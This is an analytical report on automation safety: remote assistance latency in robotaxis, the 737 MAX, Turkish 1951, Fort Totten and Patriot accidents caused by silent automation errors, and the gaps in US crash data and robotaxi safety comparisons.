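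The delay in sending information between a vehicle and a remote person is called latency. A car keeps moving while the signals travel and while the person reacts, so the distance it covers before responding is

distance = speed × (latency + reaction time).

At 35 mph, a car covers 51.3 feet a second. With 0.3 seconds of latency and 1.5 seconds of reaction time, it travels about 92 feet before the brakes come on, and firm braking at 0.8 g adds about 51 feet. The table shows the distance before braking at three speeds.

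| Speed | During 0.3 s of latency | During 1.5 s of reaction time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 1 foot | 4 feet | 5 feet |
| 10 mph | 4 feet | 22 feet | 26 feet |
| 35 mph | 15 feet | 77 feet | 92 feet |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That figure does not apply directly to remote assistance, and the office found no research or federal standard that sets a safe limit for it. The companies argue that latency matters less in assistance because the software handles urgent driving. They are right about collisions, since preventing them is not the remote assistants' job. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 35 mph travels about 257 feet in five seconds.

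If a remote agent answers slowly, the scene can change before the advice arrives. A bus driver might switch on the red lights just after the agent has correctly answered that they are off, so the car must check again before it moves. Most of the delay is the time the agent takes to look and decide, so a faster network would only partly solve the problem.

The same reasoning applies to Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Their median latency is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. Markey's office treats the extra delay as a serious added risk. The round-trip difference is 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 35 mph travels about 10 feet. That would matter for remote driving, but it is much shorter than the seconds a person needs to answer a question.

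### What the Senate inquiry found

The table combines the companies' letters with the findings Markey's office published in March 2026. Latencies are typical one-way values unless noted otherwise.

| Company | Where remote staff work | US driving licence | Latency (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Required | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Required | 100 to 140; worst case 500 |
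| Motional | Nevada | Held by all but a few staff with disabilities | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Required | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Required, for at least three years | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Not required for staff in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Held by all staff | Worst case 333 |

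About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine licence, and Waymo says it trains them on the road rules in the places where its cars operate. A team in the United States handles the most complex work, including the response to collisions. Markey's office objects that holding a foreign licence is not equivalent to passing a US test. That concern is reasonable, since an agent may have to interpret an unfamiliar rule quickly, but the agent who made the error in Austin was in Michigan, so requiring the work to be done in the United States would not have prevented it.

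Training and working hours also vary. Motional trains its staff for about 60 days, including practice on a closed course. Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request, retrains them every six months, and withdraws certification immediately after a mistake. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's staff work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

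Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. Speed matters because cars are waiting for answers, but timing agents could also encourage them to answer before they are sure. Nothing published so far shows that this happened in Austin. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its practices followed the industry's guidance. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but it does not show how often agents give wrong answers.

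All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. Waymo said the figures would help its competitors. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. These percentages show that the type of work has changed, but they don't measure how much of it there is.

Markey's office wants the figures because frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. They would be a weaker measure of safety than they seem. Waymo says that better software has reduced its requests per mile, which may well be true, but software that had become overconfident would also send fewer requests. To tell the two apart, regulators would need to know how many errors the cars made without requesting help, how often staff answered wrongly, and how often the cars acted on wrong answers.

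Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate these practices.

### Crashes under remote driving

When a person drives a vehicle remotely, the software no longer blocks bad decisions. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a crash that Tesla reported to NHTSA. After a Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston, a remote operator drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph.

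This was the first such report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote. Walford notes two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026, but searching the reports by driver category would have missed both.

The low speed limited the damage in Houston but did not prevent the crash. At 2 mph, a car travels about five feet during the 1.8-second delay in the table, so a remote driver who notices a stump four feet ahead will probably hit it. Walford does not say whether delay, a poor view or misjudgement caused the crash. Tesla allows remote driving only after staff have tried every other option, so remote drivers tend to take over in awkward places where the software has already failed to find a way out.

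No official investigation appears to have attributed a death to remote assistance or remote driving staff. Markey's report mentions no such death, and the pedestrians in San Francisco and Santa Monica both survived. Less serious incidents are much harder to judge. Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter.

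## Do aircraft, trains and missile batteries fail in the same way?

Pilots, rail controllers and missile crews supervised automation long before drivers and remote operators did. They work in teams and usually have more training than drivers, but official investigations of four sets of accidents found that similar failures still get past them. The deadliest of the four was the pair of Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

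### One faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610

A wing that meets the air at too steep an angle stalls, meaning it no longer produces enough lift. Engineers call this angle the angle of attack, and a 737 measures it with a small vane on each side of the nose. On the MAX, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the measured angle was too high. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and it relied on just one of the two vanes.

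Flight 610 left Jakarta on the morning of 29 October 2018 with a left-hand sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the error to a repair company that had most likely miscalibrated the sensor in 2017. An engineer had fitted the sensor the day before the crash. At one point in the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one read −3. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but MCAS responded as if it were.

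One bad sensor set off several warnings in the cockpit, but none of them identified it. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally means a stall is near, and it kept shaking for most of the flight. Messages also showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots turned to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which the first officer needed more than a minute to find. It was unlikely to help much, because it defines a speed reading as unreliable only if it is wrong by more than 20 knots, and the pilots' readings differed by about 15.

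The flaps came up about two minutes after take-off, and MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended again, which disabled MCAS, though neither pilot knew it existed. Nearly three minutes later, the flaps were up again. Over the next five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times, and each time the pilots brought it back up with the electric trim switches on their control columns.

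In one cycle captured by the flight recorder, MCAS took six seconds to lower the stabiliser's trim setting from 6.2 units to 4.7, where a lower number means more nose-down. The captain had to hold his switch for about eight seconds to undo this, and MCAS started again five seconds later. Using the switches was the normal way to correct an unwanted movement, but it also reset MCAS, which allowed it to move the stabiliser again.

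The captain then asked the first officer to take over without saying how much trim he had been using. The first officer trimmed in shorter bursts, and the nose-down movements built up.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by first officer | Trim setting after MCAS stopped (units) | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | Not given |
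| 39 | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 1 | Until the end | None | Not given | Not given |

The captain had held altitude by keeping the setting above 5 units. Once it had fallen to 0.3, the first officer could not hold the nose up, although he eventually pulled on the column with 103 pounds of force. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

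### What the pilots did not know

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. It reasoned that the function was automatic, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures would cover a fault. KNKT thinks knowing about MCAS would have improved the crew's chances.

Experience on older 737s could also mislead a pilot. Pulling back on the column normally stops the electric trim from moving the nose down, but Boeing had disabled this cut-out while MCAS was operating. A pilot who naturally pulled back when the nose fell could therefore find that the trim kept running. The large trim wheel in the cockpit spins when the stabiliser moves, but the rattle of the control column may have covered the sound.

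Boeing intended every MAX to display a message, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Because of a software mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. Dekker and Woods write that 80% of the MAX fleet was flying without a working alert. The aircraft on Flight 610 was one of these, and its pilots had no way to know that the message could not appear.

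The missing alert would have identified the bad sensor, but it would not have told them about MCAS. It might have been most useful the night before, when a different crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. Those pilots also had a shaking column and repeated nose-down trim. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used two cut-out switches to turn off the electric trim, as the "runaway stabiliser" procedure requires. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

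That crew had some advantages. An engineer had told the captain about the replaced sensor, and another pilot travelling on the flight helped in the cockpit. But the crew did not mention the shaking column or the runaway-stabiliser procedure in the maintenance log. As a result, the engineers in Jakarta did not have the facts they needed to find the fault, and the next morning's crew never received a warning that might have saved them.

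### Why Boeing relied on the pilots

During development, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because of this rating, Boeing did not have to carry out its most detailed failure analyses or feed MCAS from a second sensor. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds, by pulling on the column and then trimming away the extra force.

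KNKT notes that this assumption followed official US guidance and was standard in the industry. But Boeing's simulator tests for the rating never let MCAS move the stabiliser to its full limit of 2.5 degrees, and Boeing did not assess the combined effect of repeated activations and all the other alerts. Pilots in the real flights took longer to react because they responded to the growing force on the column rather than to MCAS itself, and they did not trim as consistently as Boeing had assumed.

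The official method for calculating the risk of system failures leaves out human error, even when the design depends on a person to deal with the failure. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let *f* be the rate at which a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading, and *h* the share of crews who fail to correct the result. Then

crash rate = *f* × *h*.

If the sensor goes wrong once in 100,000 flight hours and crews always respond correctly, *h* is zero and there are no crashes. If 1% of crews respond incorrectly, there is one crash in ten million hours. Regulators generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion hours, so that rate would be 100 times too high. Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation on a passenger flight, and only one, on the night before the first crash, landed safely. Three cases are too few to estimate *h*,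 but they make an assumption of zero look very optimistic.

### The second crash

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board, Key.Aero reports. By then, airlines knew about MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators had ordered them to pass on Boeing's instructions for stopping unwanted stabiliser movement, but had not required formal training.

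The Ethiopian pilots used the cut-out switches, which stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was already pointing the nose down. With the electric trim off, they had to turn the trim wheel by hand. Dekker and Woods explain that the aircraft was flying too fast for this to work, because the pilots could not overcome the force of the air on the tail. Their remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS. It pushed the nose down again, and they could not recover.

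The instructions told the crew how to stop MCAS but did not ensure that they could undo what it had already done, and a supervisor needs to be able to do both. The person watching a robotaxi can keep it stopped while someone works out what to do, but an aircraft has to keep flying after the crew turns off the faulty function.

Ethiopia's investigators blamed the repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and the false sensor reading that triggered them, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, called this explanation incomplete. Aviation Week reports that the NTSB argued the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The pilots had also left the engines near take-off power, which kept the speed high and made the wheel harder to turn.

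### Would a second sensor have been enough?

Many people see the MAX crashes as a basic engineering mistake with a known solution. Aircraft designers have long used several sensors for important functions, and MCAS should have compared readings from two. Others emphasise the role of the pilots, who had a procedure that had already worked once.

Dekker and Woods accept that standard sensor design could have prevented these crashes, but they consider that remedy too narrow. They argue that any powerful automated system will sometimes model its surroundings incorrectly, and that fixing one sensor does not prepare a company for the next such error. They find the argument about the procedure equally narrow, because people who find an escape route after a crash have time and knowledge that the pilots lacked. They want companies to treat "wrong, strong and silent" automation as one of the main hazards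 in every safety analysis.

The case for a second sensor is very strong for these two crashes. On flight 610, the two sensors' readings already differed by about 21 degrees during the take-off run. Software can't determine which sensor is wrong from two readings alone, but MCAS could have stayed off when they disagreed, since the aircraft could fly safely without it in normal conditions.

But the two explanations fit together awkwardly. Boeing could justify a single sensor because it counted on pilots to correct a false activation, so a second sensor was necessary only if pilots could not do this reliably. Dekker and Woods are right that Boeing's reasoning is the deeper problem, because it can lead to the same mistake with any sensor. Their general remedy is harder to test than a second sensor, however, and it would have been a poor reason to delay adding one.

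### The engines that went to idle near Amsterdam

Another 737 had crashed ten years earlier after software accepted a single false reading. On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with 135 people on board. The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was about 2,000 feet up.

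According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the autothrottle, which controls engine power, took its height from the left altimeter unless that altimeter detected a fault in itself. The altimeter had detected no fault and classed its reading of −8 feet as valid. As the aircraft began its final descent with its flaps out, the autothrottle therefore entered a mode meant for the last moments of a landing, below 27 feet, and cut the engines to idle.

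The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct. It kept the aircraft on the normal path to the runway by raising the nose further and further as the speed fell. The autopilot was still flying the approach while the other part of the automation was carrying out a landing.

At first, nothing looked wrong. Air traffic control had kept the aircraft high and turned it towards the runway late, so the pilots needed to descend and slow down at the same time, and they expected idle power. Dekker (2009), in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, calculates that the aircraft behaved as the crew intended for about 70 seconds. The display showed "RETARD", as it does during an ordinary descent at idle power.

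The speed then fell below the 144 knots the crew had selected. They were finishing the landing checklist, and the first officer was still in training on the route. Dekker argues that to catch the error, they had to notice that the speed had not stopped falling and the engines had not sped up again. People find it very hard to notice when something hasn't happened, especially when the automation has just done what they wanted. A driver waiting for a car to brake has a similar problem.

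The control column began to shake at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain then took over, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the throttles back to idle. Nine seconds after the shaking began, the crew had the throttles fully forward, but the aircraft had already stalled about 350 feet above the ground. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

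The crew knew that the left altimeter was faulty, because the captain's display showed the false height and a third pilot in the cockpit had pointed out the error. They were using the right-hand autopilot, which has its own altimeter, and Dekker thinks their training would have led them to believe that this protected the flight. Nothing in their manuals explained that the autothrottle would still use the left altimeter.

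Boeing had more information, because in 2004 its safety review board had discussed two incidents in which a negative altimeter reading put the autothrottle into landing mode, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. The board concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in. The Dutch Safety Board thinks Boeing should have told airlines about the danger. It also acknowledges that only a few of the roughly 400,000 technical reports Boeing received each year concerned this fault, and that pilots often did not report it.

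The Board and Dekker disagree about how much to emphasize the crew's actions. The Board faulted the crew for not monitoring the speed and for not breaking off the approach when they were still completing the checklist below 1,000 feet. It also recommended that Boeing and regulators consider an audible low-speed warning. Dekker, whom the Board had commissioned, objected to telling pilots to watch the automation more closely while a single sensor could still cause the same failure. The Board did not publish his study for more than a decade, until the day after a newspaper described its findings, according to The New York Times' *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*.

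This failure was less silent than the one on flight 610, because both pilots' displays showed the airspeed, and its frame changed colour and flashed at 126 knots. Closer monitoring would very likely have saved the aircraft. But a design that relies on pilots noticing a fault in the 24 seconds before a stall warning, during the busiest part of a flight, leaves very little room for an ordinary lapse in attention.

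### The missing train at Fort Totten

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The operator of the moving train and eight passengers died. The NTSB found that the signalling system had stopped detecting the stationary train.

A railway can detect trains by dividing the line into sections, each with a track circuit. A transmitter sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and stop the signal from reaching the receiver, so the system treats a missing signal as a sign that the section is occupied. This design is fail-safe because a broken wire or power failure also stops the signal, and the system then keeps trains out of the section even if it is empty.

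At Fort Totten, the trackside electronics had begun to produce a stray signal that resembled the real one. It reached the receiver even when a train was standing on the rails, so the section appeared empty. The designers had protected the system against the loss of the signal, but not against a false signal that looked valid. Norbert Wiener had seen this weakness in fail-safe devices.

The circuit had repeatedly failed to detect trains since technicians replaced a component five days earlier. Earlier trains had rolled on into the next section, where the system detected them again. The train on 22 June was moving more slowly and stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The system then sent the train behind it speed commands for a clear line. The operator of that train applied the emergency brake when the stationary train came into view, but too late to stop.

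### Alarm overload

The control centre's computer raised an alarm when a train disappeared from a track circuit. But it also raised thousands of other track-circuit alarms every week, and staff had become used to clearing them.

This is alarm overload, in which people receive more alarms than they can properly assess. It can happen even when nobody is lazy. If a control room receives 1,000 alarms a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes about 167 hours of work a day, or seven people on duty around the clock. If one alarm a week is dangerous, a controller who clears every alarm without looking will be right 6,999 times out of 7,000.

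An error can therefore be silent in practice even when the computer has recorded it correctly, because the people in charge can't pick it out.

The Metro system could have separated some of the alarms by the danger they implied. A circuit that detects a nonexistent train delays passengers, while one that misses a real train can cause a fatal collision. Giving priority to alarms that suggested a missed train would have left staff with fewer urgent alarms, though there might still have been too many to investigate unless Metro also repaired the faulty circuits.

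The pilots of Flight 610 faced a different kind of overload. They received several alarms at once, about airspeed, altitude and a possible stall. Each alarm was a response to something real, but the common cause was one sensor. The crew needed a display that grouped the symptoms and showed their source, and a better filter for false alarms would not have helped much.

Metro had also missed an earlier chance to find the fault. In 2005, train operators near Rosslyn station had braked by hand to avoid two collisions after a track circuit failed to detect a train. Metro's engineers then developed a better test for such circuits, but Metro did not make sure that technicians used it across the network. The NTSB included this omission in the probable cause of the Fort Totten crash, along with the failure of the track circuit at Fort Totten.

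### Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles

In the cases so far, the automation failed to detect a danger or responded to a false measurement. The Patriot air-defence system made a different error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it tracked real aircraft but misclassified them. Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it treats as threats, either automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight path matched the programmed description of one. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment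 had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming towards them. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

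A British board of inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. The battery's crew had trained more to respond to generic threats than to identify false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder to check the system's classification against the wider air picture.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, when people would have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

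Missiles were rare among those sorties, as a stopped car is among thousands of road signs. If the software had recognised all nine missiles but mislabelled one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missile labels, and more than four in five of its missile labels would have been wrong. The real error rate may have been far lower, but several batteries could track the same aircraft many times, so even a very rare mistake had many chances to occur.

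Unlike a robotaxi that is unsure about a school bus, the operators could not safely wait for more evidence, because the missile could kill them if the label was right. Their decision to fire is understandable, but it depended almost entirely on the label, since they had little time and few independent facts with which to challenge it.

### Bad readings and wrong labels

| Case | What the automation registered | What was true | What people could see | Deaths |
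|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Nose dangerously high | Angle of attack safe | Many alerts, none about MCAS | 346 |
| Flight 1951, 2009 | Height of −8 feet | About 2,000 feet up | "RETARD", a false height on one display, then a flashing speed reading | 9 |
| Washington Metro, 2009 | Empty track | Stationary train | One alarm among thousands | 9 |
| Patriot, 2003 | Incoming missiles | Allied aircraft | A threat label and little time | 3 |

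Only the Patriot shootdowns were clearly misclassifications, and they were also false alarms.

In both kinds of Boeing accident, MCAS or the autothrottle applied its rules correctly to false input. The Metro collision involved both false input and misclassification, because a stray signal led the equipment to classify an occupied section of track as empty.

In the aircraft, train and missile battery failures, as in the Uber crash in Tempe, the next step in the chain received input it was designed to accept. For example, a height of −8 feet is a permitted reading for an aircraft on the ground. Designers also relied on people in similar ways. Boeing judged in 2004 that pilots would catch the autothrottle's error and later that they would correct MCAS, much as designers who set a high threshold for emergency braking rely on the driver to notice a stopped car.

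The comparison is weaker for the cause of the original error. MCAS, the autothrottle and the track circuits followed fixed rules that people had written or built into the equipment. An engineer can read such a rule, feed it a false value and reproduce the failure. A second sensor often exposes the false value. For example, two angle-of-attack vanes on the same aircraft should give nearly the same reading.

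Modern cars recognise objects with neural networks that have learned from examples. These networks can mislabel an object even when their input is good, and nobody can trace the error to a single written rule. A second camera would help if the first one was dirty, but it might give the same network another clear picture of the same unfamiliar object. The Patriot's classifier comes closer to this problem, because friendly aircraft could fly paths that fitted its description of a missile, but people had written that description and could narrow it.

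Road vehicles also contain fixed rules. Uber's engineers chose to discard an object's history when its label changed, and Ford's chose a speed above which the cruise control ignores stationary cars. Boeing's experience applies directly to such choices, which a reviewer could have found and questioned before anyone drove the car. It is much less useful for a network that fails to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

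## How much can incident reviews tell us?

Nobody knows what share of fatal crashes involve silent failures. To calculate it, researchers would need to know which fatal crashes happened while automation was in use, and whether the system in each one was wrong about the road and gave no usable warning. US records do not reliably contain either piece of information.

In 2025, 36,640 people died on US roads, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. The NTSB fully investigates only a small number of road crashes and tends to choose ones that raise new safety questions. Because of this selection, its reports are poor evidence of how often errors lead to deaths, though they are very good evidence of how an error can lead to one.

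Crash files also leave out errors that harmed nobody. If a system overlooks 1,000 stopped cars and drivers brake in time for 995 of them, at most five of those errors will appear in a crash database.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the driver's part. Suppose investigators find that the driver was looking away in eight of ten crashes. How much looking away raises the odds of a crash depends on how often drivers who use the system look away, which the crash files don't show. If they look away 20% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 16, but if they look away 60% of the time, it multiplies them by less than three.

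### Missing data from the two Fords

The Fords that crashed in San Antonio and Philadelphia were modern, connected cars, but they recorded very little about their automation. The BlueCruise module kept only two seconds of data in Philadelphia and none in San Antonio. Ford suggested that the San Antonio data was missing because the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage showed its hazard lights flashing after the crash, and the NTSB never found the cause of the data loss.

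Ford also collects data from its cars over mobile networks (telematics). The driving data it received from the San Antonio car ended five and a half minutes before the crash, and it received none for the Philadelphia trip. Ford had not designed the programme to detect crashes, and its cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Since Ford took that long to learn of two fatal crashes, it could easily miss a less serious one altogether.

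Investigators needed Ford's help to read the automation data, and Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB says that without that help, neither its own staff nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. A police officer without it would probably record an ordinary rear-end collision.

No US rule requires cars to record what their partial automation was doing. In the European Union, all new passenger cars have had to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash since July 2024. NHTSA amended the US rule on crash recorders in 2024 to extend recordings from 5 seconds to 20, but the amendment does not cover automation. In 2025, the agency dropped a plan to propose adding automation data.

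### Why manufacturers' counts are not comparable

NHTSA's 2021 reporting order applies to crashes a company knows about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 reports of crashes involving partial automation. It heard about 16 of them from drivers or their representatives. Only two reports list telematics as the source, and according to the description in one of those, the driver told Ford. The database gives no clear source for 11 others.

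Tesla filed 2,439 reports in the same period, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers, and listed telematics as the source in 83% of them. Nine carmakers filed fewer than ten reports each. These counts are not a reliable way to compare how dangerous the cars are. Partial automation is common in other brands too. A study of carmakers that account for 80% of US passenger vehicles, which did not include Tesla, found that 54% of their 2023 models could keep themselves centred in a lane. The NTSB accepts that differences between the systems may explain some of the gap in reports, but thinks many crashes probably go unreported. Even complete counts would not give crash rates, because companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive with automation on.

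The reporting threshold also depends on the level of automation. A crash involving a Level 2 car has to be reported only if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or the crash involves a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Companies that run more highly automated cars had to report almost any physical contact until June 2025, when NHTSA introduced a minimum level of property damage for reporting (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). A robotaxi's scrape against a kerb in 2024 could therefore appear in the records when the same scrape by a Level 2 car would not. Any drop in robotaxi reports after June 2025 may partly reflect the new threshold.

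### What studies of crash records find

Researchers have looked for patterns in these records despite their gaps. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, an early and much-cited 2018 study by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, covers tests in California between September 2014 and November 2016, in which 144 vehicles from 12 manufacturers drove about 1.1 million miles. The companies reported 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the test driver. The researchers converted the scanned reports to text and used software to sort them by key phrases. They attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the road and make decisions.

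These results are dated because they describe prototypes from a decade ago. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch drove only 0.4% of the miles but reported nearly two-thirds of the disengagements, so the overall pattern depends heavily on their cars and how they wrote their logs. Disengagement records are also a poor guide to silent failures, because a disengagement happens only when the driver or the software notices a reason to hand over control.

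Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, used federal reports from 2021 to July 2024. One algorithm sorted the 2,380 records left after data cleaning into four groups of similar crashes, and a second searched each group for conditions that tended to occur together. Most of the crashes happened in daylight and clear weather, and they were concentrated between 2 p.m. and 7 p.m.

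Many people drive on clear afternoons, so nobody can tell how dangerous those conditions are without mileage for each time of day. The researchers removed duplicates by report number, but this can miss cases where two companies file separate reports on one crash. For example, General Motors and Cruise both reported each Cruise crash. Teoh and colleagues combined the reports on more highly automated cars up to the end of 2024 and found that 1,692 records described 977 incidents.

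*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses the federal data without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for automated driving systems and human drivers. It does not measure which group crashes more often. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026 and used a language model to sort the companies' written descriptions into standard crash types. The comparison uses only the 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, the years for which a national sample of police-reported crashes was available.

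Jang found two differences between driverless and human-driven cars that held under every definition of a reportable crash tested. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and so did single-vehicle crashes, at 0.19 to 0.56 times. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated car hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it.

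Jang also describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which compared 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles under matched conditions. Crashes were less likely with automation in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. NHTSA is investigating crashes in low sun, so the dawn and dusk result is worth following up, but the study combined supervised and driverless cars, so it cannot show which kind has the problem.

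Jang's checks on the data raise doubts about any study of this kind. In 791 incidents, only the automated car was towed, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage alone would not explain the difference, since the automated car is usually the one that gets hit. Fleet operators tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a count of "tow-away crashes" makes robotaxi crashes look more severe than they are.

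Other weaknesses favour the companies, whose staff write the descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the language model, working only from the descriptions, identified seven of them. Jang attributes this to the way the companies frame events. The description did not mention the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one deployed. A researcher counting misclassifications would depend on the same descriptions, and a company has little reason to volunteer that its software mistook a person for something else.

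### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Incident rates that look similar can measure different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, which looks similar to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But as the paper cautions, its incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while its mileage covers only California.

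Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the United States has about 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, according to Waymo. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the rate of crashed vehicles.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists. It is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It divides crashes into 11 types, and Jang reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance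 in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58).

People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate, which makes its own reduction in injury crashes look larger. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. The adjustment is reasonable because Waymo has to report its own injury crashes.

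Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The rates below are per million miles and exclude motorways.

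| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Two crashes in Austin are too few to support any conclusion about that city. The study's method is independent, but it relies on Waymo's crash descriptions and mileage. No other company published enough mileage for a comparison, so the result does not extend to the rest of the industry. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that, because the data are inconsistent, there is no common standard for judging the companies' safety claims.

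Empty cars also affect the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had no occupants. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes of automated and human-driven cars cause an injury. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, but it is not evidence of better driving.

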